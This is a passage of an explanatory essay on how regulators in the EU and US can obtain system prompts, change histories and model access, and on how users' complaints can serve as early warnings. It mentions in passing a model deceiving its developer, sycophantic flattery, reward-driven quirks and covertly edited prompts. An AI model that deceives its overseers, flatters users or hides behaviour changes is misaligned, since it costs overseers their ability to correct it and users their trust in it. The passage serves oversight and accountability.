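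The security argument for keeping prompts secret is weaker when people can extract them. Once a prompt is on GitHub, attackers have it, while most users still don't know it exists. ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* reported warnings that criminals could exploit Anthropic's published prompts, but judged that publication had not significantly increased the threat. A safeguard that fails once someone reads it is not very strong anyway. The case for hiding the exact conditions that trigger an automated check is stronger, because an attacker could use them to stay just below the limit.

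The commercial argument supports keeping prompts from competitors, but not from regulators, who can read them in confidence. A company that refuses to publish a prompt could publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The public would see when and how often the prompt changed. An official who later received the text from the company could check it against the fingerprint. Someone would still have to verify that the product used the fingerprinted text.

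### What European officials can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, Article 53 requires providers of these models to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Providers must also give information to businesses that build products on the models.

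Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to cover training methods, the reasons for key design choices, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". In principle this includes reward signals, so the law can require disclosure of the kind of cause that OpenAI found for its models' mentions of goblins. But a general description of the reward would probably not have mentioned goblins, since OpenAI itself had not noticed the connection.

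The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, mentions system prompts, although Annex XI does not. Under the Code's Measure 7.1, companies report to the AI Office on how they intend a model to behave. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the report must include the system prompt, the model's principles, how it should rank instructions, and the topics it should refuse. The Code refers to "the system prompt" as though there were only one, but a company may use several versions and add blocks for different features.

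This commitment covers only models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code states that it applies to the providers of such models "and not AI systems", meaning the products built on them, so the commitment does not cover Northline's prompt. When the Code appeared, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, declined to sign any of it.

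The Code also does not create a full record of changes. Companies must update a report when they have grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. An employee's overnight edit might not require an update, even if it made a chatbot bring up South Africa in replies to pictures of dogs.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request a provider's documentation or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Old prompts, edit histories and test results could qualify if they are relevant to a duty in the Act, but a complaint that a chatbot has become curt probably would not justify a request.

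If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, and can use independent experts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that the Office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. With that access, the Office or its experts could run the ablations that outsiders could not run on Grok or WhatsApp's chatbot. They would need the old model as well as the old prompt to investigate an incident from months earlier. Under Article 101, a company that gives incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

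The public gets less, because the Code encourages companies to consider publishing their model documentation but does not require it, according to Freshfields. A business that uses a model has stronger rights than the public. It can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and a model company that has signed the relevant chapter normally has 14 days to answer. If Northline operated in the EU, its engineer could ask whether the model had a known tendency to avoid questions about money owed. The answer would be more useful to her than the prompt for the model company's own chatbot, which her product doesn't use.

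### Consumer protection and incident reports in the United States

The US has no equivalent federal law on AI models, and the procurement rules that followed Gemini's altered images cover only what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broader powers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and Section 20 lets the agency demand documents, written answers and testimony when it investigates them. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer protection laws.

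An investigator could use these demands to seek the evidence that was missing from most disputes about motive, such as the messages in which managers discussed lowering Claude Code's effort, or the drafts of WhatsApp's instruction about regulators. In a deception case, the agency has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove motive, so a company that promised never to weaken a product and then did so could not use its private reasons as a defence.

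The FTC can also use Section 6(b) to order companies to report on their practices without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent these orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. It asked how they develop and approve characters, turn users' inputs into answers, and test for harm. Companies often define a chatbot's character in a system prompt, so a complete answer might well include hidden instructions. The agency generally keeps this material confidential, so users who suspect hidden instructions may never find out whether they were right.

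State laws on incident reports are much narrower. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for the safety incidents it defines. Neither law would require developers to report flattery, mentions of goblins or a three-week drop in programming quality.

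California's law still matters to users because it requires the state to accept reports from the public as well as from companies. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. An employee can know who asked for an instruction and why, which testing will not reveal.

### Early warnings and false alarms

Users' theories are most useful to these authorities as a sign of where to look. Developers noticed that Claude Code was getting worse before Anthropic could reproduce the problem, and people on X saw Grok's May 2025 replies before xAI explained them. Waiting for proof of the cause would have wasted this early warning. A regulator can check whether behaviour has changed without accepting the complainant's explanation.

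False alarms waste time and can make a company's staff slower to believe the next report. This may have happened at Anthropic, which had looked into earlier complaints and found nothing widespread. False alarms also make it easier for a company to give a narrow denial. If an official had asked Anthropic in April 2026 only whether it was rationing Claude's reasoning according to demand, the company could have said no without mentioning the lower default effort or the fault in idle sessions.

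A focus on prompts can also be too convenient for a company, which can win approval by deleting an embarrassing line without changing the training that produced the behaviour. Anthropic handled the self-harm problem more responsibly, disclosing it and saying it was also working on training. But an overseer who had looked only at the improved answers in the app could have concluded that the problem was solved.

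Overseers would do better to name two dates and ask the company for everything that changed between them, including the model, the prompts, the tool descriptions, the default settings, the routing and the servers. They would also ask which tests the company ran on each change and which customers received it. This request works even if the users' theory is wrong. For Claude Code, it would have covered the default effort, the fault in idle sessions and the word limit, as well as adaptive thinking, which Anthropic's postmortem left out.
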